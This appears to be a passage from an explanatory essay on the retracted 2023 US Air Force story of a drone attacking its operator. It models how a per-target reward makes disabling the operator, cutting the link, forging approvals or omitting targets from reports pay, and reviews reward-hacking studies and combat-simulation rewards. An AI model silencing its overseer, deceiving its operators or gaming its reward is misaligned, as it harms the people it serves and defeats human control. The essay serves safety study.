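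In the statement, which the society also added to its write-up on 2 June, Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke". Tuquero's *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed* (2023) quotes it at length. He described the story as a "thought experiment" that people outside the military had come up with by reasoning about what such a drone would probably do. He said the Air Force had never run the experiment and would not need to run it to see that this was "a plausible outcome". He also said the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, real or simulated. The society announced the revised article on Twitter the same day, in a post that Aviacionline's *USAF official denies that AI-controlled drone has turned against its human operator* (2023) reproduces.

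The two official explanations don't quite match. Stefanek said the remarks were "taken out of context," which implies that whoever repeated them was at fault, while Hamilton said he "mis-spoke." Hamilton's explanation fits the write-up better. If Robinson and Bridgewater quoted him accurately, he said "We were training it in simulation," and more context would not make that a hypothetical.

Nobody has established where the thought experiment came from. Full Fact had no further details of it or of its origin outside the military (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, 2023). The Vice article compared the story to a paper, co-written by a researcher affiliated with Google DeepMind, in which an AI eliminates potential threats to its goal, but the similarity doesn't show that Hamilton got the story from that paper.

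Hamilton has added little in public. His test wing told reporters who asked for an interview that he was unavailable, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*. When DefenseScoop asked again two weeks later, for *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled* (2023), the Air Force replied only that it had quickly clarified his statement. *Airman Magazine*, an Air Force publication, also recorded a podcast with him. In *At Altitude*, Eddins introduces it by complaining that films and social media show AI violently turning on its creators, and does not mention the drone.

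### Copies without the correction

The uncorrected story is still online alongside the corrected article. Readwise, a service for saving and annotating articles, hosts a copy of the society's write-up as first published, without the note of 2 June. Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation* includes the denial and the correction, but its headline still describes a simulation. Willison added a note to his quotation explaining that the story was a thought experiment.

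Versions in other languages were often worse. The Serbian state broadcaster RTS published the story as a simulation on 2 June, the day of the correction. SEE Check's *Did an American AI drone kill the operator?* (2023) found that many media outlets in the region never passed on Hamilton's clarification. Reuters' *Simulation of AI drone killing its human operator was hypothetical* (2023) found that people were still sharing the story after he had withdrawn it. A Russian-language version from CTV.by, a Belarusian site, was still online, uncorrected, on 5 October 2026. It has no publication date, so it is not evidence that anyone has repeated the error recently.

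Retelling also changed the story. CTV.by took it from the Russian agency RIA Novosti, which took it from The Guardian, and in the CTV.by version the drone had orders to destroy air defences "by any means". Hamilton's quoted words contain no such order. In the radio item, the drone kills the operator and then destroys the tower with no retraining in between, which leaves out the penalty that supposedly caused the second attack. For an engineer, the penalty is the most interesting part because it makes the story about a badly patched reward rather than a disobedient machine.

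### Telling a test from an anecdote

Someone reporting a real test could answer six questions, and the answers would let an outsider judge what the test showed.

| Question | What the Hamilton story offers |
|---|---|
| Who ran it? | "We" in the talk; nobody in the Air Force after the correction |
| On what simulator? | no name or description |
| With what reward? | points for destroying SAM sites, later a loss of points for killing the operator; no amounts |
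| How many runs? | no number |
| What logs exist? | none that anyone has published |
| Has anyone repeated it? | no, and the story contains too little to repeat |

Each answer would rule out another explanation. A learning system tries actions at random early in training, so a drone that hits its operator once in ten thousand runs may have learned nothing. Logs would show whether the attacks became more frequent as training went on, and whether the score rose after them. Knowing which simulator was used would help settle whether a weapon could hit the operator in the simulation. Before the correction, a reporter noted in The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was* that it was unclear when the test took place and whether it was entirely virtual or partly live.

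Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that he had assumed Hamilton meant a seminar war game, in which people sit around a table and decide what each side's equipment would do next. The BBC report *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test* mentions a similar suggestion from social media that, if anything had taken place, it was more likely a planned scenario than a drone that learned during the task. An exercise in which people choose the drone's actions can help find hazards, but only the ones those people think of.

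The War Zone noted that press officers at headquarters might not know about an obscure test at Eglin, so the denial could be wrong. That is less likely now that Hamilton, who commanded the operations group at Eglin, has also said that no test took place. Channel 4 and Full Fact both said they could not check every simulation the US military has run. But Hamilton was the only known source for this one, and he withdrew his account, so the story is not evidence of what planners have done. The same six questions apply to better-documented cases, such as Eurisko, a program that designed a winning fleet for a war-game tournament in 1981.

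### Twenty targets and a veto

The reasoning in a thought experiment can still be sound. Suppose a drone scores 1 point for each SAM site it destroys. It faces 20 sites, and the operator vetoes 30% of the attacks. If the drone obeys, it scores 14 on average. If it first disables the operator, using up the time and weapons for 2 sites, it scores 18 by destroying all the others.

The trainers now subtract points for harming the operator. Any penalty above 4 brings the score for the attack below 14. But the drone can also cut the communications link, which avoids the penalty because the operator is unhurt. If the drone loses 3 sites by doing this, it scores 17.

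| Scoring rule | Obey | Disable the operator | Cut the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point per site; silence counts as permission | 14 | 18 | 17 |
| The same, minus 5 for harming the operator | 14 | 13 | 17 |
| The same, minus 5 for either | 14 | 13 | 12 |
| Firing needs a positive "yes"; no penalties | 14 | 0 | 0 |

The second row reproduces Hamilton's story, including the switch from operator to tower. The third row looks safe only because the table covers just three options. If the drone could fly behind a ridge, out of radio range, and lose only 4 sites by doing so, it would score 16. The vetoes take away 6 points on average, so any way of escaping them that loses fewer than 6, counting penalties, scores higher than obeying. The trainers therefore have to find every such route and penalize it enough, because the drone could exploit any they missed.

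If there are N targets, the operator vetoes a fraction v of them, the drone misses c targets by attacking the operator, and the penalty for the attack is p, then the drone gains vN − c − p by disabling the operator. The gain grows with the length of the mission. With 60 sites instead of 20, the vetoes take away 18 points and the attack gains 16 before any penalty, so the 5-point penalty that worked earlier is far too small. With 20 sites and a veto rate below 10%, the attack loses points even without a penalty. The operator is therefore in more danger the more often they object. That is a bad property in a weapon, since the operator would object most often when the drone was choosing its targets badly.

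### What the arithmetic assumes

The 18 points depend on several choices by the designers, most importantly that silence counts as permission. If the drone may fire only after the operator says "yes", disabling the operator or cutting the link leaves it with no permissions and a score of 0. Requiring a "yes" therefore removes the gain from every method of silencing the operator, including methods nobody has listed. However, it also means that the drone cannot attack anything if enemy jamming cuts the link. An air force might let silence count as permission for that reason, which would restore the incentive to silence the operator.

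Under a "yes" rule, the drone could still gain 6 points by getting approval for the sites the operator would have refused, because all 20 sites still score. It could leave a nearby hospital out of the picture it sends back, or forge the "yes". The rule protects the operator's life and radio mast, but designers also have to make sure that the drone's reports are accurate and the approvals are real.

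The veto must also either stop the shot or carry a penalty for ignoring it. If the drone could ignore the operator without penalty, it would score 20, and attacking anyone would waste weapons. The War Zone asked how a system that needed human approval for a strike could have struck its operator without any. The approval rule may have covered only SAM sites, or the trainers may have discouraged disobedience with points instead of blocking it. Suppose they subtract q points for each veto the drone ignores. Ignoring all six then yields 20 − 6q. Once q exceeds one third, this is less than 18, and attacking the operator first becomes the best plan because a dead operator issues no vetoes. A larger penalty for disobedience therefore gives the drone a reason to prevent the order not to shoot, without making it value the order.

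Disabling the operator also raises the drone's score only if destroying vetoed sites still earns points. In a simulation, the designers could decide beforehand which six sites the operator will reject and award nothing for destroying them. A drone that disabled the operator and attacked 18 sites without knowing which six would be rejected would then score 12.6 on average, which is worse than obeying. Withholding these points is difficult outside a simulation, because nobody can record the vetoes that a disabled operator would have given.

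Alternatively, the designers could give the drone the point whenever the operator vetoes an attack. Obedience would then score 20 and the attack 18. But a vetoed attack would earn its point without using a missile, so a drone with few missiles could gain points by proposing targets that the operator is sure to refuse.

The remaining assumptions concern the simulator and the training. The simulator has to include an operator that a weapon can destroy, and destroying it has to stop the vetoes. A designer interested only in attacks on SAM sites would have no reason to build either feature. The War Zone also asked why the programmers would subtract points for attacking friendly forces instead of blocking such attacks, for example by geofencing, which bars a vehicle or its weapons from an area. A geofence around the operator would remove the 18 but leave the tower's 17, unless it also covered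 the tower.

Even with all this in place, a system that learns by trial and error has to happen to attack the operator early in a mission to learn that doing so raises its score. With 6 sites left, the operator will veto only 1.8 strikes on average, which is fewer than the 2 sites the drone gives up by attacking the operator, so the drone would learn from late attempts to leave the operator alone. A planner whose model includes the operator, the veto and the effect of a missile can compare the 18 sites it expects to destroy if it attacks the operator with the 14 it expects otherwise, without any trials.

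The experts DefenseScoop interviewed disagreed about how much of this is realistic. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said that learning systems do surprise people, though rarely because they develop a higher-level understanding that leads them to turn on a controller. More often they take directions literally or find a flaw in the reward. His example was a program that learned to pause *Tetris* before the last brick fell, so that it never lost. The veto calculation is like the paused game, since the drone needs no concept of a controller to score 18 instead of 14. Scharre's distinction is therefore a stronger objection to the story's language, in which the drone "realises" and "decides", than to its outcome.

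Shanahan went further and said the events could not have happened as described. He argued that the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons, under Directive 3000.09, would have caught the problem. His objection is about what the military would build and approve, while Hamilton's claim is about what a certain kind of reward would favour, so they could both be right. A reviewer who knew to ask about silence and permission would probably catch this flaw, but a review gives less assurance about the ridge.

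Stratton and Kehrt, reporting for the news site The War Horse, quote RAND researcher Benjamin Boudreaux, who warns that AI may cause harm in situations it wasn't trained for. Hamilton's story illustrates a different danger, because the drone is in exactly the situation its trainers prepared it for and pursues the score they gave it. More varied training would only give it more chances to discover that attacking its operator raises its score.

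So the outcome is plausible under certain conditions. Attacking the operator scores best if the planner is rewarded for every site destroyed, the veto works only while someone can deliver it, and the operator can be harmed in the model or simulator. We can't tell from the arithmetic how often designers make all those choices together.

### Learning as though nobody will interrupt

Two theoretical papers study how to remove the incentive to silence the operator, so that designers don't have to block each way of doing it. The earlier one, *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or, for a larger reward, fetch boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and then a human has to shut the robot down and carry it in. Interrupted trips earn less, so the robot learns to stay indoors. The interruptions have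 in effect become part of the robot's task, though nobody meant to change it.

Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's policy, during which the human's choice of action overrides the robot's. Roughly, they call a learning system safely interruptible if it still learns to behave in the way that would be best if there were no interruptions.

Some learning methods already have this property. Q-learning estimates the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the value of the best action available afterwards, whatever the system actually does next, so the estimate does not fall if a human forces a poor action at the next step. Sarsa, a related method, uses the action the system actually takes next. Forced actions therefore do lower its estimates, and the system learns to avoid situations in which people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong prove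 that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. They prove a similar result for an idealised learner with unlimited computing power in deterministic environments.

Without vetoes, attacking every site scores 20 and disabling the operator first scores 18. A safely interruptible drone would therefore learn to leave the operator alone and attempt all 20 attacks, though the operator would still stop 6 of them.

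The result depends on how engineers build the veto. If the operator's refusal replaces "fire" with "hold", and the learning system records "hold" as the action taken, the proof applies. If the drone instead requests permission, is refused and receives no reward, the refusal is part of its environment. An ordinary Q-learner would then learn a value of 14 for obeying and 18 for the attack. Hamilton's description sounds more like the second design, though it is too vague to be sure.

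The proof also requires the learner to keep trying every action in every situation, including those in which the operator interrupts. Interruptions must therefore sometimes fail during training, and can become fully reliable only gradually. Engineers can arrange this in a simulator, but hardly with live weapons. The guarantee also covers only what the system eventually learns, and it may try attacking the operator many times before then.

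Even a drone that meets every condition spares the operator only because attacking would lose it 2 sites and bring no benefit in a world without vetoes, not because it protects the operator as a friendly asset. If the operator's building stood in the line of fire to an extra SAM site, destroying the building could raise the score to 21, and a safely interruptible drone would learn to destroy it. Such a drone also learns nothing from the vetoes. It would keep trying to attack the same six sites indefinitely, and they would survive only as long as the operator vetoed every attempt.

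### The off-switch game

A planner could instead treat the veto as information about what people want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and colleagues studied this idea in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A robot is considering an action worth U to a human, where U may be negative. The robot does not know U and has only probabilities for its possible values, but it wants whatever is best for the human. It has three options:

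- act at once, for an average value of E[U];
- switch itself off, for a value of 0;
- propose the action and let the human decide.

A rational human who knows U will allow the action if U is positive and switch the robot off otherwise, so the third option, proposing the action, is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, proposing the action is at least as good as either alternative. It is strictly better when the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, and the robot then has a reason to keep its off switch working.

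Suppose each site the drone might attack has a 70% chance of being an enemy site, which is worth 1 point, and a 30% chance of being an ally's, which loses 1 point if destroyed. The operator can tell them apart, but the drone can't. Attacking a site without asking is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average, and asking first is worth 0.7. Over 20 sites, the drone scores 14 with the operator's help. If it disables the operator, it has 18 sites left at 0.4 each and scores 7.2. The number of targets, the veto rate and the number of sites lost by attacking the operator are the same as before, but the attack now cuts the score by about half.

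This result depends entirely on the drone's uncertainty about what the sites are worth. A drone that is sure every site is worth 1 point learns nothing from a veto, so the comparison goes back to 18 against 14. Hamilton's drone is in that position because its reward is a number of points per SAM site, with no way to represent doubt about whether a site should be destroyed. A drone that starts out uncertain could also become certain too soon. If it became wrongly convinced that the ally's sites were worth a point each, the operator would again be an obstacle.

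The operator's judgement must also be good. If the operator gives the wrong answer for a fraction e of the sites, whether friendly or hostile, asking is worth 0.7 − e per site. Once the operator is wrong more than 30% of the time, the drone does better by attacking without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find more generally that the more mistakes the human makes, the more uncertain the robot must be before deferring is worthwhile. Operators who are tired, rushed or working from a poor video link may make many mistakes, but a planner that overestimates operators' error rate would stop deferring to reliable ones.

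The operator's usefulness, like the relay stations' signal, gives protection only while it lasts. Once the drone has asked about the last site, it has no reason to avoid a route home that endangers the operator, unless U includes the operator's safety.

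## Documented cases and experiments in simulation

Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat built at Stanford, is probably the oldest planner with a reputation for destroying its own forces. It helped him design the fleets that won a war-game tournament in 1981 and again in 1982. According to a story that still circulates, it won the second time by sinking its own damaged ships so that they would not slow the others down. Eurisko actually ran, unlike the drone in Colonel Hamilton's story, and Lenat published a detailed account of it. The account covers most of what an outsider would want to know about a reported test, but its section on the fleets contains nothing about ships sinking themselves.

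### Eurisko's fleets

The game was Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of up to 100 warships and then fights other players' fleets. *EURISKO*, Lenat's 1983 paper on the program, counts about 50 design choices per ship, most with around ten possible values. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand and gave the program a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one huge gun. Eurisko altered the design, simulated a battle between the two versions, and generated rules that could explain which one had won. It then used those rules to guide the next alterations.

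Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that the program fought about 10,000 battles, each lasting two to thirty minutes. Lenat reported 1,300 hours of computer time, which would average just under eight minutes a battle, consistent with that range. He reviewed the results every morning, deleting rules he thought wrong and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and the program 40%, and said neither could have won alone.

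Eurisko's 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and armed with many small weapons. In a typical tournament battle, the first exchange of fire reduced it to 81 ships and the opponent's fleet from 20 to 15. After the fourth exchange, Eurisko had lost 50 ships and had 46 left, while the opponent had lost 19 and had one left.

Lenat faced no penalty for losing those 50 ships, because the organisers restored a winner's fleet in full before the next battle. In that respect, a ship lost on the way to victory was like a relay station in plan B. Lenat wanted to win a tournament and had no wish to keep imaginary ships afloat for their own sake, so his objective did not omit a constraint. The ships were closer to decoys than to friendly assets. The constraint would be missing only if a navy with real crews adopted the same objective, and Lenat warned that little of what Eurisko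 found applied to real naval design. Most of it exploited quirks in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and carried 101. The first such hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

The claim about self-destruction comes from Malcolm Gladwell's *How David Beats Goliath*, published in The New Yorker in 2009. Relying on Lenat, Gladwell wrote that the organisers made the agility of the whole fleet count in the second tournament, in 1982, and that Eurisko responded by having damaged ships sink themselves, which raised the fleet's agility again. Neither Lenat's 1983 paper nor Johnson's 1984 article includes this account. Lenat described the 1982 fleet as mostly very fast, completely unarmoured ships, with one almost undefended ship playing a key role. Johnson wrote that the organisers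 announced the final rules only a week or so beforehand and that Lenat won anyway.

Gladwell's version therefore depends on Lenat's memory 27 years later, and other details had changed by then. The 2009 article describes a thousand defenceless, immobile ships going into battle, but the 1983 paper puts the first fleet at 96 ships, just under the legal limit. That fleet was slow but heavily armoured, and the 1982 fleet was unarmoured but fast, so the remembered fleet seems to combine the two.

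Having crippled ships sink themselves could well have worked. If a fleet can manoeuvre only as well as its least agile ship, one crippled ship with an agility of 1 reduces a fleet with forty-nine undamaged ships from an agility of 6 to 1, and sinking it restores the 6. Lenat's paper also records that the new rules banned repairs, so the fleet could not fix the ship instead. The paper gives the 1982 fleet only a paragraph, so the lack of any mention of ships sinking themselves is weak evidence that none did. The tactic is best described as something that one participant, the one best placed to know, recalled long afterwards and that nobody wrote down at the time.

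Even if Eurisko's fleet did scuttle its damaged ships, it isn't clear that the decision came from the program. Eurisko designed the fleets before the tournament, and Lenat played them. In the 1981 final, Lenat explained to his opponent how a single unhittable ship could hold the line while the others withdrew for repairs, and the opponent surrendered. A player decides whether to scuttle a damaged ship during the battle, so the choice could have come from a rule Eurisko wrote or from Lenat himself.

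Eurisko's source code is now public. After Lenat died in 2023, enthusiasts found it in SAILDART, an archive of old files from Stanford's AI laboratory, and posted copies online. The general program could show that Eurisko was capable of inventing such a rule. To establish whether it did, someone would also need the 1982 rules as Lenat entered them and the fleet design and battle orders those runs produced.

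### The starved crew

In the second well-known case, a NASA team simulated a long space flight with three crew members and a limited supply of food, water and electricity. They used a genetic algorithm, a search method that tests many candidate plans, keeps the best, and mixes and alters them to make the next batch. The algorithm looked for plans that kept "one or more" of the crew alive for as many days as possible. The results climbed from 300 days to 350 and 375, then jumped to about 900. The team found that the plan withheld food and water from two of the crew at the start and gave everything to the third. When they changed the criterion to require all three to stay alive, the result fell back to 350 days.

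This is a clear example of an omitted constraint. The team obviously wanted all three people alive, but the stated criterion gave no weight to the second and third survivors. Killing them also raised the score, because the extra days came from their rations.

The NASA story comes from a comment that a user of the link-sharing site Lobsters wrote about *Tales from the Trenches*, a 2015 Game Developers Conference panel in which game developers Dill, Graham and colleagues described their worst AI mishaps. GDC (2016) posted the video of the session on 31 October 2016. The comment opens by calling the story an anecdote that one of the user's professors told about his time at NASA. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, reproduces the comment as report 420 under the panel's title, *Tales from the Trenches* (2016). Its copy omits the opening sentence and begins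 with "His team", so readers of the database can't tell who "he" was or that the story is second-hand. The database also files the report under an incident about recognising battle tanks in pictures.

The story passed from an unnamed professor to an unnamed student, then to a website and then to an incident database. It has no date for the work, no name for the simulator and no record of any run. A reader who finds it in the database may take it for a recorded incident, but the database holds only a copy of the comment.

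A simple calculation can at least test whether the numbers are consistent. If the ship uses a fixed amount of supplies each day, plus one ration for each living person, then three people for 375 days and one person for 900 days use the same total when the fixed amount is about 0.43 of a ration, which is plausible. The final 350 days is harder to explain, because the search had already reached 375 before the jump. Perhaps the 375-day plan already let somebody die near the end, which the criterion allowed, or perhaps the professor was giving round numbers from memory. Either way, consistent arithmetic shows that such a result could happen, but a good storyteller with an engineering degree could make up consistent numbers without running a simulation.

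*Distributed, Autonomous Control of Space Habitats* (Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Subramanian, 2001) describes NASA work of this general kind, which used genetic algorithms and other learning methods to run a simplified life-support system for a crew of four. The planner controlled how much energy went to the air, water and food systems, how hard the crew worked, and when stored supplies were used. In one set of runs, its score was the mission's length in ticks, nominally an hour each, raised to the fifth power.

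When the algorithm had to choose one setting and repeat it at every tick, the best mission lasted 31 ticks. A simple policy of using up the stores first, which the researchers worked out by intuition, lasted 56. When the algorithm could choose a sequence of settings for several ticks in a row, the best mission lasted 702 ticks, or about 29 days. The plan let the crew's air and water fall to very low levels, then released a pulse from the water store and another from the air store, and repeated this until the stores ran out.

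Nothing links this simulation to the anecdote, although both involve a genetic algorithm, a NASA crew and a sudden jump in survival. The numbers differ, and the simulation could not have produced the famous plan because it modelled the crew as a single unit, so one member could not starve while another ate. The jump in survival also came from a better way of representing plans, while the criterion stayed the same.

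The published work is still a better-documented example, though of a milder omission. In the simulation, a mission ended for lack of air only when each person's supply had stayed below a quarter of a unit for more than three ticks, and for lack of water after more than ten. Short of those limits, poor supply did not harm the crew's health. It only reduced their scientific work, which did not count when the score was mission length. A planner rewarded for mission length therefore had an incentive to keep the crew barely supplied. Kortenkamp and colleagues wrote that in a real system any learning around a human crew must stay within guaranteed safety margins, but their simplified simulation included no margin above the point at which the crew was lost.

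For a later learning system, they also tried a reward that took some account of supply. They multiplied the square of the scientific output by the levels in the stores and by the crew's waste air and water, which indicate how much clean air and water the crew had received. That system could choose only when to use each store, and it also settled on pulses. A crew needs enough air every hour, but a total can be high when large supplies in some hours make up for shortages in others.

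### Experiments with a second score

A controlled experiment avoids having to trace a story to its source. The designer writes a reward with a known gap, keeps a second score that includes the missing item, and compares the two after training. Three experiments from 2017 to 2022 did this most clearly, measuring an effect that the anecdotes only illustrate. They are now dated because they used small networks trained from scratch on a single task.

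*AI Safety Gridworlds* contains the simplest of the three. An agent on a tiny grid has to reach a goal, but a box blocks its way. The agent can push the box but not pull it. It earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per move.

| Route | Moves | Where the box ends up | Reward | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the box down | 5 | stuck in a corner for good | 45 | 35 |
| Go round and push it sideways | 7 | where the agent could still move it back | 43 | 43 |

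The second score, which the agent never receives, subtracts 10 points for a box stuck in a corner. Agents trained with A2C and Rainbow, two standard methods of the time, both learned the five-move route, which saves two moves but leaves the box permanently stuck. A penalty of more than 2 points in the reward would have made the longer route score higher. An omission like this can be simple to repair once somebody notices it, and this one was easy to notice because the grid contained only one box.

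*SafeLife*, which Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley released at the Partnership on AI in 2019, made the world much harder to supervise. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die at each step depending on how many living neighbours they have. An agent moves through the grid, creating and destroying cells. The agent is rewarded for a task such as building a pattern in marked places or clearing unwanted cells. Green patterns are unrelated to the task, and the agent should leave them alone.

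In *SafeLife*, an agent that removes one cell from a stable pattern can set off changes that destroy neighbouring cells many steps later, after the agent has moved on. Some levels also change by themselves, so comparing the end of a run with its beginning would count changes that would have happened anyway as the agent's. Wainwright and Eckersley therefore compared the green cells after a run with those in a run where the agent did nothing, and measured how far one arrangement would have to shift to become the other. A commander would need the same comparison to separate a planner's damage from the enemy's, but it requires a simulator that can replay the same events without the planner. Researchers later used *SafeLife* to test several methods for limiting side effects.

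Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested what happens as agents become more capable, which neither of the environments above does. They used the flawed rewards they had classified for traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game, and varied network size, training length, the precision of the agent's actions and the noise in its observations. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. In some cases the true reward dropped sharply at a particular level of capability because the agent had switched to a different kind of behaviour.

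In one traffic simulation, the planner controlled some of the cars where a slip road joined a highway. The designers wanted short journeys for everyone, but they rewarded the planner for average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge the cars into the traffic. Larger ones learned to stop a controlled car on the slip road, so that nothing behind it could merge and the highway stayed clear. To take invented figures, if 44 cars merge and all travel at 18 metres per second, the average is 18. If 4 wait on the slip road while 40 travel at 25, the average rises to 22.7, even though the 4 waiting cars never arrive.

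The drivers stuck on the slip road are people the system is supposed to serve, so this experiment is the closest of the three to a planner that sacrifices its own side. It also weakens a natural defence of an incomplete objective, that it has worked well so far. A tester who had tried only the smaller networks would have seen average speed and journey times improve together and concluded that average speed was a good substitute for journey time. Not every flawed reward that Pan and colleagues tried led to harm, however. Whether greater capability hurts depends on whether there is behaviour for the agent to find that scores better but is actually worse.

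### Own losses in combat simulators

Designers of combat simulators have to decide how many points to deduct when a friendly tank is destroyed, even if that number is zero.

Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, gave that question an explicit answer. Working at the US Army Research Laboratory, they had a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, write courses of action, the military term for alternative plans. The test was Operation TigerClaw, a scenario built in the video game *StarCraft II*, in which 16 friendly units cross a river by four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. The score has four terms:

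- 10 points gained for each unit that advances over a bridge;
- 10 points gained for each enemy unit destroyed;
- 10 points lost for each retreat back over a bridge;
- 10 points lost for each friendly unit destroyed.

A friendly unit is therefore worth exactly as much as an enemy unit or a bridge crossing. A unit that crosses and is then destroyed contributes 0, the same as one that never left. If all 16 units crossed, destroyed the entire enemy force and were themselves destroyed, the total would be 160 + 170 − 160 = 170 points, against 330 for the same victory without losses and 0 for staying at home. The term for losses gives a higher score to a victory with fewer losses, but no number of losses can bring the score for a victory down to that of staying at home.

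The researchers generated five plans with each version of the language model system and simulated each plan ten times. With text input alone, the plans scored higher on average than those of every earlier AI system, and the best version, after human feedback, came within 3.4% of an expert human player's score. But the language model's plans lost more friendly units than the other methods did, while destroying about as many enemy units. The expert lost the fewest friendly units and destroyed the most enemy units.

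Goecks and Waytowich did not break the score down by term, but if kills were about level and losses were higher, the language model's extra points must have come from the score's other terms, which covered the bridges, with more units crossing or fewer turning back. Its side was in effect trading units for movement at the rate the score allowed. This also explains how the expert could do better on both kills and losses and still finish only slightly ahead.

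The paper attributes the losses to the language model giving each unit a single order at the start, which the unit followed until the battle ended, while the other methods and the human could react throughout. This is plausible, since a tank that cannot retreat will be destroyed more often. But the wording of the task may also have contributed. The model's mission statement was to cross the river, destroy all hostile forces and seize the objective. It didn't mention keeping friendly units alive, and the closest instruction was a general requirement that each plan balance cost and risk against the advantage gained. The two rounds of human feedback were about which targets to attack and which bridge the scout should hold, not losses. Repeating the runs with an instruction to keep casualties low would help separate the two explanations.

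The model could order a unit either to move to a place, attacking hostile units on the way, or to attack a particular hostile unit. It could not order friendly units to attack each other, so the harm a plan could do to its own side came from where it sent people.

Chance, Pender and colleagues trained a simulated enemy, the Red force, with no penalty for losses. Their study, *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, was done for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research arm of the UK Ministry of Defence, so that British planners could see how Red might respond to their own Blue force. It used two scenarios in different simulators. In one, Red aircraft have to destroy Blue tanks before the tanks capture two bridges. In the other, Red defends a stretch of coast with a frigate, F-35 jets and other weapons.

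| Scenario | What earns points | What costs points | Penalty for losing a unit of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| *COA-GPT*, river crossing | 10 per bridge crossing, 10 per enemy unit destroyed | 10 per retreat over a bridge | 10 |
| Dstl, air attack | 1 per Blue unit destroyed; 1 for destroying all Blue armour, paid to each surviving Red unit | a small charge for every step a unit stays alive | none |
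| Dstl, coastal defence | 0.5 per move, 5 per attack; for a win, 100 plus 1 for each of the 10,800 steps left over | 10 for straying out of the area; a move into impassable terrain earns nothing | none |

The coastal reward closely resembles the relay station example. Winning 100 steps sooner earns 100 extra points, with no penalty for losing the frigate to do it. Red has a reason to keep the frigate only to the extent that the ship is likely to provide more moves, more attacks or a better chance of winning.

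In the air attack, only units that are still alive receive the bonus for victory, which gives each one some reason to survive. Chance and colleagues also included a penalty for each step a unit stays alive, to encourage decisive action. This gives units a reason not to survive, because a destroyed unit no longer incurs the penalty. If an aircraft has used its last missile with 200 steps to go, its side wins 91% of the time, and later points count as much as earlier ones, then survival is worth 0.91 to it minus 200 times the penalty. At any penalty above about 0.0046 per step, the aircraft would score better by being shot down. The actual penalty may have been too small for that, but a term that seems only to encourage speed can lower the score for keeping one's own pilots alive.

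After training, the air force won 91% of its campaigns, compared with 27% for a plan that a person had specified. In the coastal scenario, the best version, whose reward also included a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations, won 85%. Chance and colleagues remarked that a real Red commander might find the trained system's risks unacceptable, as one would expect when the reward did not penalize losses. But it is unclear how much of the 91% win rate came from ignoring losses, because the trained system also differed from the human's plan in almost every other respect.

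Red also protected some assets that helped it win. It learned to guard a satellite ground station with its fighters, because the station relayed information that made victory more likely. It also protected its strike aircraft, which were critical to the mission, by attacking Blue's air defences before sending the aircraft against the tanks. The reward had no term for either asset. Red protected them only because they were useful, and nothing in the reward would have led it to keep protecting them after the battle.

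Leaving out losses was defensible for the study's purpose, because the designers were on Blue's side and had no wish to keep Red's aircraft safe. A Red planner that ignores its own casualties can also reveal reckless attacks that Blue might otherwise dismiss. Chance and colleagues suggest that their approach could also train a Blue force, but the same reward would then omit the protection of Blue's own aircraft, which the designers would certainly want.

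In the coastal scenario, Red units could be ordered to attack only enemy units. In the air scenario, they could be ordered to use a weapon or countermeasure, and it is unclear from the study whether a weapon could hit another Red unit. If it could, Red would have lost no points for the hit itself.

A 2025 study by the Defense AI Observatory at Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg shows how hard it is to diagnose this failure from behaviour alone. It simulated fast attack craft trying to get past a frigate to the tanker it was escorting, with AI agents on both sides learning from repeated runs. In *Thinking Before Sinking*, a review for a British naval journal, Livsey (2025) complained that the attackers closed in with little regard for the range of their weapons. One craft carrying missiles with a range of 150 miles came close enough for the frigate's short-range guns to destroy it.

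A reward without a term for losses could produce this result, but so could too little training or a simulator in which long-range missiles seldom hit. Livsey thought the team would benefit from having a warfare officer or weapon engineer, and expected better modelling, changes to the reward and a few million more runs to help. Telling the causes apart would require seeing the reward and then changing it.

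None of these combat studies compares the same planner with and without a penalty for friendly losses. Goecks and Waytowich reported only runs with the penalty, while Chance and colleagues reported only runs without one. The comparison would be straightforward in the Dstl scenarios. Someone could train Red twice, once with the published reward and once with points subtracted for each Red unit lost, and count the victories and Red losses in each case. The same test would reveal nothing about *COA-GPT*, because its language model never trained on the score. Removing the 10-point penalty would change the scores its plans received but not the orders in them.

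## Writing the protection of friendly assets into the planner

Designers who know which assets matter can write the protection into the planner themselves. In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (1994), Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, worked out how a planner could handle such an instruction. They imagined a program that is told to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable documents without first copying them to tape. Their title comes from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which put human safety above obedience. They wanted a planner that would refuse any order it could carry out only by causing this kind of harm.

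### Dont-disturb and restore

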